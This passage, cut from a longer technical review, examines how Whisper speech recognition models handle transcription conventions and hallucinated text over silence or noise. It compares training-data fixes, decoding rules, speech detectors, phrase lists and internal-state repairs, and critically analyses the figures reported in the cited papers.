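| New embeddings only, with tags | 53.0% | 78.9% | 12.3% |
| Decoder trained, with tags | 90.7% | 93.8% | 9.4% |
| Decoder trained, without tags | 80.7% | 60.1% | 18.8% |

Training only the new embeddings raised the German F1 from 10% to 79%. Some of this gain could come from spelling, because the new tokens include standard forms of "uh" and "um", which Whisper otherwise spells in various ways. But a repeated word needs no new token, and the F1 for repetitions rose from 4% to 83% in German and from 8% to 45% in English. The encoder and decoder hadn't changed, so Whisper must already have been able to detect and transcribe these repetitions. It presumably learned to do so from the verbatim transcripts in its web data, which were too few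 to make this its usual behaviour.

The tags remained useful after the researchers trained the decoder. Without them, the same model's German F1 dropped from 94% to 60%. Adding 10,000 German verbatim recordings to the training data raised the untagged result only to 74%, still below the 94% that the tagged model reached with no German verbatim data.

Without tags, the model also wrote disfluencies when the reference was an intended transcript, which roughly doubled its WER on the English test. But in intended mode, the tagged model omitted 2.7% of the English words it should have kept, compared with 1.4% for the original Whisper.

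The test speech is fairly artificial. The 202 German utterances are scripted and were recorded by researchers who acknowledge that they aren't trained speakers. The English set is larger, with 4,707 or 4,957 utterances (the paper gives both figures), but they are all studio-quality recordings of one speaker. German is closely related to English, so the same tags might work less well in Japanese or Arabic.

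### Other ways to set the convention

*CrisperWhisper* (Wagner, Thallinger and Zusag, 2024) describes an earlier model from the same team that always writes verbatim transcripts. The team trained large-v2 further on meetings, podcast clips with fillers and read speech. On AMI, the model's WER fell from 16.8% to 9.7%. Omissions fell from 11.8 points to 2.3 (the paper calls this measure an insertion rate but says it counts omissions). That drop is larger than the drop in WER, so other errors must have risen from about 5 points to 7.5. The pattern on TED-LIUM was similar, with other errors rising from 0.9 points to 2.5. CrisperWhisper's better scores on these two collections therefore come from omitting fewer words, and mostly reflect a closer match to the references' transcription convention.

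CrisperWhisper has no switch, so it is a poor choice for anyone who wants tidy text. It also transfers less well to other languages, with an F1 of 60% for German disfluencies, compared with 94% for the tagged model. The later paper attributes this to a change in the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, made to get more precise time stamps.

Rev's speech recogniser, Reverb, lets users set the transcription style to any value from 0 (edited) to 1 (verbatim). In *Reverb*, Bhandari, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained it on 120,000 hours of English with verbatim transcripts and 80,000 hours with lightly edited ones, all by human transcribers. They added layers near the start and end of both the encoder and the decoder to control the style.

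At the halfway setting, Reverb mixes the two conventions. In one podcast clip it keeps "if you if you", drops a repeated "and", and cuts "it's it's a it's a long list" to "it's a long list". A transcriber following either style guide wouldn't have written this. An untagged model trained on mixed data might produce similar output by accident, which would count as a fault. Yet Rev's team found that readers preferred the halfway style for captions because it keeps the content but fits better on the screen, though the team doesn't say how many readers it asked.

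On podcasts for which Rev had made two reference transcripts, Reverb had a WER of 8.0% in verbatim mode and 7.1% in edited mode, each measured against the matching reference. Whisper large-v3, which has no such modes, scored 10.7% against the verbatim reference and 11.4% against the edited one. Rev's own transcribers wrote these references, which favours Reverb. On GigaSpeech, whose references they did not write, the research version of Reverb scored 11.1%, slightly worse than Whisper's 10.0%. Bhandari and colleagues attribute this to the collection's short clips, which suit their model poorly, but unfamiliar transcription conventions may also have contributed.

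Developers can also try to set the transcription convention by selecting data. Vesterbacka, Rekathati and colleagues trained Whisper further on 56,514 hours of Swedish at the country's National Library (*Swedish Whispers; Leveraging a Massive Speech Corpus for Swedish Speech Recognition*, 2025). About 60% of the hours came with subtitles, and Swedish television subtitles tend to condense what people say. The team then trained this model into two versions, a standard one on 8,533 hours of closely matching transcripts and a subtitle-like one on 15,942 hours (*Welcome KB-Whisper, a new fine-tuned Swedish Whisper model!*, 2025).

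This experiment is nearly ideal because both versions start from the same model and only the later data differ, but those data don't differ much. The team selected recordings for both versions by measuring how closely each transcript matched two machine transcripts, with looser limits for the subtitle version. Every recording that met the standard limits also met the subtitle limits, so the standard set should make up just over half of the subtitle set.

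The model card, KBLab's *KB-Whisper Small*, also describes a third version, called strict, that transcribes more of what the speaker said. For the largest model, the error rates of the three versions are within 0.2 points of each other on all three test sets. Those sets consist mainly of prepared sentences and single words, which leave little to condense, so the scores barely measure differences in style. Recorded conversation with both kinds of reference transcript would be a better test.

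### Empty transcripts for audio without speech

Developers who want a model to produce less text when nobody is speaking can train it on audio without speech, paired with empty transcripts. Several teams have done this without measuring its effect separately.

Vesterbacka and colleagues included 100 hours of non-speech, about 0.2% of their Swedish training data. They suspected that Whisper hallucinates because it was trained on too few such examples, but they report no test on silence. For CrisperWhisper, Wagner and colleagues paired noise with an empty transcript in 1% of the training samples, roughly 15,000 over the whole run. They then transcribed the AphasiaBank recordings on which Koenecke and colleagues had found hallucinations. CrisperWhisper produced no harmful hallucinations but got stuck in loops on 10 recordings. Wagner and colleagues could delete the loops automatically because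 the model's time stamps gave the repeated words durations of less than 50 milliseconds.

This result is weak evidence that the empty transcripts helped, since OpenAI's own service later failed on only 12 of the same 187 recordings. CrisperWhisper also differs from large-v2 in its tokeniser, transcription style and training on overlapping voices, any of which could have helped.

The Malay version of turbo, which Mesolitica trained partly on non-speech audio, wrote words for only 16.7% of the silent clips in Zolkepli's benchmark, compared with 59.5% for the original turbo. But it recovered only 41.1% of spoken stock phrases, compared with 69.8% for large-v3. Its weakness in other languages may explain part of that gap.

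### Teaching the phrases as speech

Zolkepli saw that the Malay model was biased against writing text, so he added recordings in which a voice actually says "thank you for watching" and similar phrases. A model trained on clips with and without these spoken phrases has to use the audio to decide whether to write them.

He made two training sets for large-v3. Both contain 27,868 clips without speech, labelled with empty transcripts, along with 5,801 clips of Malay speech and 2,514 clips of speech repeated an exact number of times. One also contains 22,845 synthetic clips of stock phrases, which lowers the share of empty transcripts from 77% to 47%. For each of 33 combinations of settings, he trained one model on each set, for a total of 66 models.

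For 30 of the pairs he used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices that add a correction to them. For the other three he trained all the weights. The table compares the two models in each pair.

| Measure | Pairs in which synthetic speech helped | Median change |
|---|---|---|
| Words written over real recordings without speech | 31 of 33 | −11.8 points |
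| Stock phrases recovered when spoken | 32 of 33 | +18.6 points |
| Average CER in 58 languages | 31 of 33 | −10.7 points |

Zolkepli chose the real recordings because large-v3 had failed on them, but that doesn't bias the comparison within a pair, since both models transcribe the same recordings.

The result on invented words is more impressive because training was so short. Each run used 16,000 clips, less than half of the smaller set. With random sampling, a model without the synthetic speech would have trained on about 12,300 empty transcripts, and a model with it on only about 7,600. The models with synthetic speech usually invented fewer words, even though they had fewer examples of silence.

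According to Zolkepli, the models need to be trained on speech containing the same phrases that they wrongly write. The experiment doesn't establish this, because he didn't try synthetic speech with other sentences. The smaller training set has hardly any speech in languages other than Malay, so 22,845 clips of almost any speech in dozens of languages might have helped the model keep its ability to transcribe. Such clips might also have taught it more generally how speech differs from noise. A third training set with equally short but unrelated phrases would distinguish between these explanations.

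### The best model and the exceptions

Zolkepli's preferred model comes from one of the runs with synthetic speech.

| Test | large-v3 | Preferred model |
|---|---|---|
| Words over silence | 61.9% | 2.4% |
| Words over real recordings without speech | 99.9% | 47.8% |
| Spoken stock phrases recovered | 69.8% | 82.7% |
| WER on LibriSpeech | 3.5% | 4.1% |
| Average CER in 58 languages | 30.5% | 39.8% |

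The 2.4% is one clip out of 42, while on real recordings the model still writes words nearly half the time. Its error rate across languages is about 30% higher than large-v3's in relative terms. All 66 models did worse than large-v3 on that multilingual test, although most kept its accuracy on English. Zolkepli also chose the best of the 66 models by their scores on the benchmark itself, so the chosen model's advantage would probably shrink on new recordings.

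In two pairs, the model trained without synthetic speech wrote words on fewer of the real recordings. The rate was 15.0% for one of these models and 7.1% for the other, the lowest in the sweep. But the model with the lowest rate recovered only 29.2% of the spoken phrases, and its LibriSpeech WER was 11.3%. Zolkepli compares it to Mesolitica's model, but the two are only partly alike. Mesolitica's model wrote nothing for 58.0% of the clips with repeated speech, while none of Zolkepli's 66 models did so for more than 0.6%, perhaps because both of his training sets contain repeated speech.

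The model that wrote words for 15.0% of the recordings is paired with Zolkepli's preferred model. Zolkepli argues that a pair is of practical interest only if both models have a LibriSpeech WER of 4.0% or less, and the synthetic speech reduced invented words in all 30 of those pairs. His preferred model has a WER of 4.1%, just above that limit.

When Zolkepli trained all the weights very cautiously, synthetic speech slightly reduced phrase recovery in one pair, from 53.5% to 50.4%. In another pair, training without synthetic speech failed, and the resulting model got almost every word of LibriSpeech wrong. He kept this pair in his totals. Without it, the count for invented words would be 30 of 32.

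An earlier failure shows how easily such a breakdown can be mistaken for an effect of the labels. In his first attempt, training went badly on a set dominated by empty transcripts but well on other sets, which suggested that the empty transcripts were the cause. The same set worked when he lowered the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the model.

The 33 pairs are not fully independent, because they share one starting model, the same training clips and a single random seed, which sets chance elements of training such as the order of the clips. They show that the result holds across many settings, but not how much it would vary with different seeds or phrases. Zolkepli is the sole author and works for Scicom, a Malaysian company whose speech synthesiser produced some of the synthetic speech. He chose that synthesiser after comparing it with competing systems, and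 he discloses the connection. The phrase test uses speech from the same synthesisers as the training clips, so some of the better recovery may be due to familiar voices. In the test in 58 languages, which uses human speakers, the synthetic speech reduced the damage from further training but did not undo it.

### Loss and capacity

A developer who chose between the training sets by training loss would have picked the wrong one. Of the 30 LoRA models trained without synthetic speech, 28 finished with a lower loss than every LoRA model trained with it. An empty transcript is a single token that is easy to predict, so a set with more empty transcripts produces a lower loss.

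The choice of which weights to adapt also mattered, but only with the synthetic speech. Whisper's layers contain attention parts, which combine information from different positions, and feed-forward parts, which process each position separately. Adapting both produced fewer invented words than adapting attention alone in all 15 comparisons when the training set included synthetic speech, but in only 7 of 15 when it didn't. The extra capacity seems to have helped only when the data contained a distinction to learn.

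The location of the adapted weights mattered more than their number. A model with 14.4 million adapted weights, spread across both kinds of part, wrote words on 69.5% of the real recordings. Another model with 62.9 million, all in the attention parts, wrote words on 89.6%.

### What a developer needs to know about the artifact

Of the 69 silent segments in the earlier training set, 19 have no text, 30 have "Thanks for watching" and 20 have a subtitle credit. A developer can change this training set in four ways.

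Deleting the 50 mislabelled segments leaves 19 correct examples. To find those segments, the developer has to recognise either the unwanted text or the silence. An incomplete list of unwanted phrases can make the problem worse. If the list contains only the credit, the developer removes 20 segments, and the share of silent segments labelled "Thanks for watching" rises from 43.5% to 61.2%.

Relabelling keeps the audio and turns all 69 segments into correct examples, but the developer must know the right transcript as well as the wrong one. A reliable speech detector is enough for silence. Restoring the hesitations to a tidied transcript is harder. *Transcription Policy as a Latent Variable* describes a model that does this, using the audio and the tidied text to write a verbatim version. The model kept 96.1% of rare words, such as names and technical terms, when it had the text, and 6.8% when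 it had only the audio. The researchers trained it to copy everything in the text and add only what was missing, so it would presumably copy a subtitle credit too.

Tagging requires the developer to know which labelling process produced each transcript, as Rev presumably does from its customers' orders, but not to find the unwanted text. One tag could mark web subtitles and another transcripts from a professional service, and the finished model would always be run with the professional service's tag. This helps with silence only if some of the service's recordings contain silence, because a service that delivers only stretches with speech provides no examples of an empty transcript.

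Counterbalancing adds good labels without removing the bad ones. Adding 57 empty segments brings "no text" to 76 of 126, or 60.3%, just above the 0.6 threshold in Whisper's silence test. For this, the developer needs only recordings that certainly contain no speech. To add spoken versions of the stock phrases, as Zolkepli did, they also need a list of the phrases the model hallucinates, which they can collect by running it on noise.

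Only OpenAI could delete or relabel Whisper's original training data. Other developers can still add tags or counterexamples by training a released model on new recordings.

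## Repairs to a finished model

Few people who use Whisper can retrain it, but the rest can still change how the decoder picks words, cut silence from a recording, or edit the transcript afterwards. Researchers have also altered Whisper's internal values while it runs, or retrained a small part of its weights.

### Whisper's own decoding rules

OpenAI's transcription program has several rules for catching bad output in long recordings. It uses beam search with five candidates and starts at temperature 0. If the text for a window looks unreliable, the program tries again, raising the temperature by 0.2 each time up to 1.0, so it may decode a difficult window six times.

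An average log-probability below −1 or a compression ratio above 2.4 triggers a retry. A log-probability of −1 corresponds to a typical token probability of $e^{-1}$, or 37%. The compression ratio is the length of the text divided by its length after compression with gzip, a standard program for shrinking files. Ten copies of a sentence compress to little more than one copy does, so a loop has a high ratio.

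A single subtitle credit can pass both checks. The Amara credit, for example, contains almost no repetition to compress, and the decoder may give its tokens a typical probability well above 37%. Whisper's silence test, which combines the same log-probability limit with the no-speech threshold of 0.6, can also miss hallucinated text. Aparin and colleagues point out that such text often has both a low no-speech probability and a high log-probability, and either one is enough to keep it in the transcript.

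In 2022 OpenAI added the rules one at a time and measured the average WER on seven collections of long recordings.

| Rule added | Average WER |
|---|---|
| None (greedy decoding) | 11.0% |
| Beam search | 10.6% |
| Retries at higher temperature | 10.6% |
| Silence test | 10.2% |
| Text of the previous window as context | 10.0% |
| First time stamp within the first second | 10.0% |

Together the rules remove about one error per hundred words. The reported WER is the same with and without the retries on all seven collections, so either the retries made no measurable difference or one row of results is a copying error. Passing on the previous window's text lowered the average WER but raised it on one collection from 4.6% to 6.2%.

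These collections are mostly speech, so a few invented phrases barely affect the WER. Beam search may do more harm than good in recordings with long stretches of other sound. OpenAI adopted it to reduce loops, but it roughly tripled the number of files with stock phrases when Barański and colleagues tested it on mixtures of speech and other sounds. Their figures imply loops in about 15% of files, whether the decoder kept one candidate or five.

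The rules are part of OpenAI's program, not the model file, so other software has to implement them again. According to Zolkepli, vLLM lacks settings for the compression limit, the log-probability limit, the silence test and the use of earlier text. Anyone who runs Whisper through vLLM has to add their own checks or do without them. Zolkepli designed a test of 34 decoding configurations, partly to find out whether a model trained to stop still needs such rules, but had not run it when he published.

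### Cutting out the silence

A voice activity detector can remove non-speech audio before Whisper processes a recording. Barański and colleagues compared this with other repairs in a single trial. As in their earlier mixtures, they padded correctly transcribed speech with up to 30 seconds of other sound, but they used new sounds that hadn't contributed to the trial's phrase list. The table covers the files in which the sound and the speech don't overlap.

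| Repair | Files with a loop or listed phrase | WER |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3% | 104.8% |
| Whisper's setting for skipping silences over 20 seconds | 14.6% | 39.8% |
| WebRTC detector | 12.5% | 68.3% |
| Silero detector | 0.2% | 8.0% |
| Loop removal and phrase list | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| Silero, then loop removal and phrase list | 0.0% | 6.5% |

Whisper made no errors on the original recordings, so every error in the table comes from the added sound or from the repair. If all the errors in the first row were in the 21.3% of files with a detected hallucination, those files would average nearly five errors per spoken word, a rate that long loops can produce.

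The WER depends heavily on the choice of detector. Silero reduced it to 8.0%, while WebRTC did worse than Whisper's own setting for long silences. Silero's 8.0% may include both invented text that isn't on the list and real words that it cut off, which the paper doesn't separate. Cleaning up the text as well lowered the WER by another 1.5 points, although only 0.2% of the files still had a loop or a listed phrase after Silero. Those few files must have contained very long loops.

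Wang and colleagues are less impressed by Silero. They cite an accuracy of only 61% on ESC-50, a collection of 2,000 environmental sounds, and warn that up to 40% of pure noise could reach the recogniser in similar conditions. However, Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala found that WhisperX, which runs a speech detector before Whisper, reduced large-v3's average hallucination rate from 47.2% to 5.2% on clips from ESC-50, UrbanSound8K and FSD50K. The two groups may not have used the same detector, and Whisper doesn't always produce text from noise that gets past a detector.

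On LibriSpeech's clear recordings in the same comparison, WhisperX rejected no speech and had a WER of 2.7%, compared with 4.1% for OpenAI's program. WhisperX may differ in other ways that improve accuracy, and audiobook readings are easier for a detector than faint or hesitant speech. Some of what a detector counted as pauses in the AphasiaBank interviews may have been very faint speech, so a program that deleted those stretches could delete real words.

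A detector keeps most of the noise from reaching Whisper, but it doesn't change what Whisper has learned to transcribe noise as. Whisper then pads the remaining audio to 30 seconds with silence.

### Deleting known phrases

Barański and colleagues built the trial's phrase list from Whisper's output in their large test on non-speech audio. They kept a phrase only if it had appeared more than four times and had a log-probability below −10 according to a separate English language model. The second condition is meant to protect phrases that people often say. "Thank you" scores just above the limit, so it stays off the list despite being the most common hallucination, while "Thanks for watching" is on it.

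Any such list will either miss some hallucinations or delete some real speech. This one leaves out "thank you", "so", "the" and eight other common outputs above the limit of −10, which together make up 39% of the hallucinations. Adding "thank you" would remove many more, but the program would then delete the phrase whenever somebody really said it. A simple text search would also shorten "Thank you very much" to "very much". Phrases already on the list carry the same risk. If a parent says "Thanks for watching the kids", the transcript could contain only "the kids".

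The limit also works against long phrases, because each additional word lowers the total log-probability. "I'm not sure what I'm doing here" meets both conditions, though it is an ordinary thing to say. The language model learned from Wikipedia, where people rarely write about themselves this way.

The researchers use forced alignment to confirm that a listed phrase is a hallucination. A second speech model matches the sounds of the phrase to the audio and checks whether each has a plausible probability and duration. This requires extra computation and the recording as well as the transcript. The trial provides little evidence of how many phrases that were actually spoken the method deletes, because its speech comes from Common Voice, where volunteers read out sentences that presumably seldom contain listed phrases such as "thank you for watching".

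The 0.0% in the table is weak evidence for the repair because the researchers counted only loops and listed phrases, which are exactly what the repair deletes. The WER of 17.1% is a fairer measure. The researchers also didn't test loop removal and the phrase list separately. Without the repair, 70.7% of the files with a hallucination contained a loop, and loops add many more words than a single phrase, so loop removal may account for most of the improvement.

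Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala's own phrase list lowered the hallucination rate only from 44.3% to 38.8% on ESC-50 and from 76.1% to 75.4% on UrbanSound8K. This is a weak version of the method, since their phrases came from a development set of 1,200 clips, while the original list came from 250 times as many. But even the original list would probably do badly on UrbanSound8K, where Whisper's most frequent output is "so".

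Zolkepli concludes that a phrase list works only once the user knows that the audio contains no speech. In that case, though, a program could delete all the text without a list. A list is useful mainly when a detector has misclassified noise as speech, and in those cases the program can't rule out that someone said the phrase.

### Three attention heads

Wang and colleagues looked for the parts of Whisper's decoder that produce text when the audio is noise. They focused on self-attention heads, small units that draw on the text so far. They switched off one head at a time and counted the UrbanSound8K clips for which Whisper still produced any text.

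Switching off head 1 lowered large-v3's rate by more than 30%, and seven other heads also had some effect. The researchers then tried combinations of the most influential heads.

| Heads switched off | Clips with output | WER, clear speech | WER, difficult speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.97% | 2.12% | 4.07% |
| 1 and 6 | 50.16% | 5.70% | 5.48% |
| 1 and 11 | 70.03% | 3.80% | 6.07% |
| 6 and 11 | 57.08% | 2.37% | 4.66% |
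| 1, 6 and 11 | 24.10% | 3.57% | 5.98% |
| 0, 1, 6 and 11 | 28.91% | 15.87% | 21.39% |

The paper therefore attributes over 75% of the hallucinations to 3 of 20 heads. But Whisper's decoder has 32 layers with 20 heads each, and the researchers later trained heads 1, 6 and 11 in every layer. If they also switched these heads off in every layer, the experiment involved 96 of the 640 heads. A head's number is only its place in a list, so there is no obvious reason for head 6 in one layer to do the same job as head 6 in another.

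The effects aren't additive either. Switching off heads 1 and 11 together left more output than switching off head 1 alone. With heads 1 and 6 already off, switching off head 11 too improved the WER on clear speech from 5.70% to 3.57%, which is strange if each head has a fixed function. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the heads interact in complex ways. They also describe the 12 heads whose removal raised the rate as robust to noise, but the rate started at 99.97%, so the increase can't have exceeded three clips.

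Switching heads off reduces accuracy on speech, so the researchers instead trained the three heads in each layer on 105 hours of non-speech audio with empty transcripts, keeping the rest of the model frozen. After five passes over the data, the hallucination rate was 15.51%, and the word error rate had risen by only 0.07 points on clear speech and 0.06 on difficult speech. The number of outputs longer than five tokens fell from 742 to 91.

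This model, Calm-Whisper, does much better than the one with a fully retrained decoder, which stopped transcribing speech altogether. The comparison shows that training fewer weights is safer, but not that the choice of heads matters. To test that, the researchers would have to train three other heads on the same data, and they report no such run. They also tested speech only on audiobook readings, which would hardly reveal whether the model had learned to leave out stock phrases that somebody really says. Training on empty transcripts can cause this problem, as Zolkepli found with the Malay version of turbo.

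### Removing a direction from the decoder

Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala modify the states of Whisper's decoder while it runs, without changing the model's weights. A state is the list of numbers that a decoder layer produces at each step, and it can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. The researchers look for directions in this space that distinguish noise for which Whisper writes text from noise for which it correctly writes nothing, and remove those directions from the states.

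To find the directions, they ran Whisper on 1,200 clips from ESC-50 and sorted the resulting states into those two groups. They subtracted a state in the second group from a state in the first, pair by pair, and used singular value decomposition, a standard method for finding the few directions that account for most of the variation in a table of numbers. If the rows of $B$ are these directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, a state $h$ becomes

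$$h'=h-\alpha\,(hB^{\top})B.$$

The term $hB^{\top}$ measures how far $h$ extends along each direction, and $\alpha$ sets how much of that to remove. For example, with $\alpha=1$ and the single direction $(1,0)$, the state $(3,4)$ becomes $(0,4)$. For large-v3, the researchers chose four directions in layer 28 of the decoder and set $\alpha$ to 1.

Applying the projection to all audio makes speech transcription worse. The gated version first runs Whisper normally, then decodes the clip again with the projection only if the no-speech probability is at least 0.05. The table shows the results for large-v3.

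| Measure | Original | Always on | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text left on ESC-50 | 44.25% | 1.50% | 8.38% |
| Text left on UrbanSound8K | 76.08% | 0.87% | 2.74% |
| Text left on FSD50K | 21.35% | 0.18% | 1.15% |
| Clear speech rejected as silence | 0.04% | 10.50% | 2.86% |
| WER, clear speech | 4.06% | 12.95% | 6.17% |
| WER, difficult speech | 5.87% | 13.13% | 6.57% |

Across three sizes of Whisper, the average hallucination rate fell from 31.31% to 2.44% with the projection always on and to 3.74% with the gate. The directions came only from ESC-50, so the results on the other two collections are good evidence that the method works on new sounds.

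The projection works by raising the no-speech probability, so more clips exceed Whisper's threshold of 0.6 and the program discards their text. It therefore only works in software that applies the threshold, which vLLM does not. Discarding whole utterances also explains most of the damage to speech transcripts. With the gate, large-v3 rejects 2.86% of the clear utterances and its WER rises by 2.11 points. A rejected utterance loses all its words, so rejection alone could produce the whole increase if the rejected utterances are a little shorter than average. The medium-sized model does worse, rejecting nearly 10% of the difficult utterances. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala suggest keeping such segments and marking them for review, which would preserve the speech but add to the work of checking transcripts.

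For some models, simpler repairs work nearly as well as the gated projection. On the medium model, lowering the no-speech threshold from 0.6 to 0.4 cut the hallucination rate from 29.5% to 13.1% and raised the share of rejected speech only from 0.14% to 0.80%. On large-v3, lowering the threshold to 0.5 barely helped, and the average hallucination rate was still 46.0%. WhisperX left text on 5.2% of clips, compared with 4.1% for the gated projection, but was more accurate on speech. The projection's main advantage is that it needs no separate detector.

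The results look far better than Calm-Whisper's 15.51% hallucination rate on UrbanSound8K, but the two papers count hallucinations differently, and Calm-Whisper's rate might be lower with the no-speech threshold enabled.

### Signals in the encoder and decoder

The encoder's output also contains information about which noises Whisper will turn into text. Aparin and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's internal state as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. For large-v3, it turns 1,280 numbers into 10,240, with 50 active at each moment. Given one noise clip that gets past Whisper's silence test and one that doesn't, a simple classifier using these features could tell which was which about 80% of the time.

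The researchers then adjusted the ten most informative features in the encoder's last layer. The share of noise clips that passed as speech fell from 86.9% to 29.0%, while the WER on clear English speech rose from 2.1% to 2.4%. Adjusting an earlier layer as well reduced the share only slightly more, to 27.3%, but raised the WER to 3.7%. The paper's headline result is the 27.3%, although the small additional reduction does not justify the increase in WER.

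The repair harmed Chinese transcription much more. The CER on one Chinese test rose from 9.3% to 42.9% with the last layer adjusted and to 59.9% with both. The autoencoder probably had no Chinese speech in its training data, and passing the encoder's states through it without adjustment roughly doubled the CER on average. A team that tested the repair only on English would have missed this.

In *Beyond Transcription*, Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on the state of Whisper's decoder at the end of each transcript. They used 400 recordings of speech and 400 of other sounds that Whisper had transcribed as coherent words. From layer 10 to layer 28, the classifiers distinguished speech from non-speech with 100% accuracy. Such a classifier could flag suspicious text with almost no extra computation, since Whisper has already computed the state.

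The classifier's perfect accuracy may be partly due to the choice of recordings. By the end of a transcript, the decoder's state reflects the words it has written as well as the sound, so the classifier could learn that a transcript of "thank you" usually comes from noise. The speech recordings were mostly of people reading aloud, who rarely say such phrases. Testing the classifier on recordings of people saying these stock phrases would show whether it relies on the sound or the text.

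A second classifier distinguished perfect transcripts from those with the most errors, at 93.4% accuracy on LibriSpeech and 88.1% on Common Voice. Glazer and colleagues call the high-error transcripts hallucinations, but they selected them by word error rate alone, so many probably contain ordinary misheard words.

They also tested sentences in which an unexpected word sounds like a more likely one, such as "white lice" where a listener would expect "white rice". Whisper wrote the wrong word in 153 of 700 cases, and the researchers trace this preference for likelier words partly to the encoder. The encoder therefore handles some language as well as sound, although language is usually described as the decoder's job. A repair to the decoder may not change everything Whisper has learned from text.

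### What the internals say about the training data

These repairs change different parts of the network, and all of them reduce the text the model produces over noise. Wang and colleagues changed attention heads throughout the decoder, the projection acts on a single decoder layer, and the autoencoder acts on the encoder. Zolkepli concluded from his adapter experiments that "learning to stop" happens in the feed-forward parts. But since changes in several places work, a successful change in one of them doesn't show that the behaviour is stored there.

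The projection's directions may not be specific to hallucination. For example, a recording of a barking dog that led the model to produce text might be paired with a recording of rain that didn't. The difference between the model's states for the two recordings would then also include the difference between dogs and rain. The researchers judge the repair by its results, so this is a problem only for explaining the fault.

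Even knowing exactly which heads are involved would reveal little about the training data, because they could be the same whichever kind of label taught Whisper to write "Thanks for watching". Distinctive wording is better evidence. Akeret cites a report that large-v2 transcribed a Swiss broadcaster's title music as "Untertitel von SWISS TXT" ("subtitles by SWISS TXT"). SWISS TXT is the broadcaster's own subtitling company, so its subtitles were very probably in Whisper's training data.

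The classifier for speech and non-speech supports one part of the explanation. If Whisper's internal states distinguish noise from speech and it still writes "thank you" over noise, then confusing the two isn't the whole cause. Training on noise labelled "thank you" would produce this behaviour however well the network could tell noise from speech, but training on too few empty transcripts might produce it too.

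OLMoASR would allow a direct test because its developers have published which transcripts they used. Researchers could look for a direction of this kind in the model, delete the subtitle credits from its training data, retrain it, and see whether removing the direction still had an effect.

Some hallucinations may come from the training settings rather than the text of the transcripts. In Akeret's first training runs on Swiss German, Whisper improved for about one pass over the data and then began to hallucinate and loop. He blames the scaling factor in low-rank adaptation, which multiplies the correction added to the original weights. After he cut it from 2.0 to 0.2, the problem disappeared for the length of the run. He concludes that the larger factor had destroyed the model's ability to end a transcript.

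However, he also changed several other settings at the same time, including increasing the batch size eightfold. Zolkepli used a factor of 2.0 in all 60 of his low-rank runs, and only one of them broke down. His runs covered well under one pass over the data, so Akeret could still be right about longer training. Either way, a developer who sees new hallucinations after adapting Whisper should check the training settings as well as the subtitles.

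### Why transcription conventions remain open

All these methods rely on the undisputed rule that audio without speech should have an empty transcript. But "I, uh, I want it" has at least two acceptable transcripts. A speech detector passes the sentence on to Whisper, the phrase list leaves it unchanged, and the projection is meant to leave clear speech alone, so Whisper applies the same convention it would have applied without them. In Akeret's Swiss German results, nearly half of the measured error came from valid differences in wording, and none of these repairs would reduce that part.

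Researchers could probably use the same tools to control transcription conventions. They could compare the decoder's states for verbatim and tidied transcripts of the same speech, find a direction that separates them, and push Whisper toward either style. A forum user found that Whisper already keeps more hesitations when its prompt contains them. But the user would still have to choose the convention.

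Loop removal can delete words that a speaker really repeated, whether or not the user wants them kept. Barański and colleagues define a loop as a repetition of the text fragment just before it, which also describes much stuttered speech. Applied strictly to "when when are you guys getting", the rule deletes one "when".
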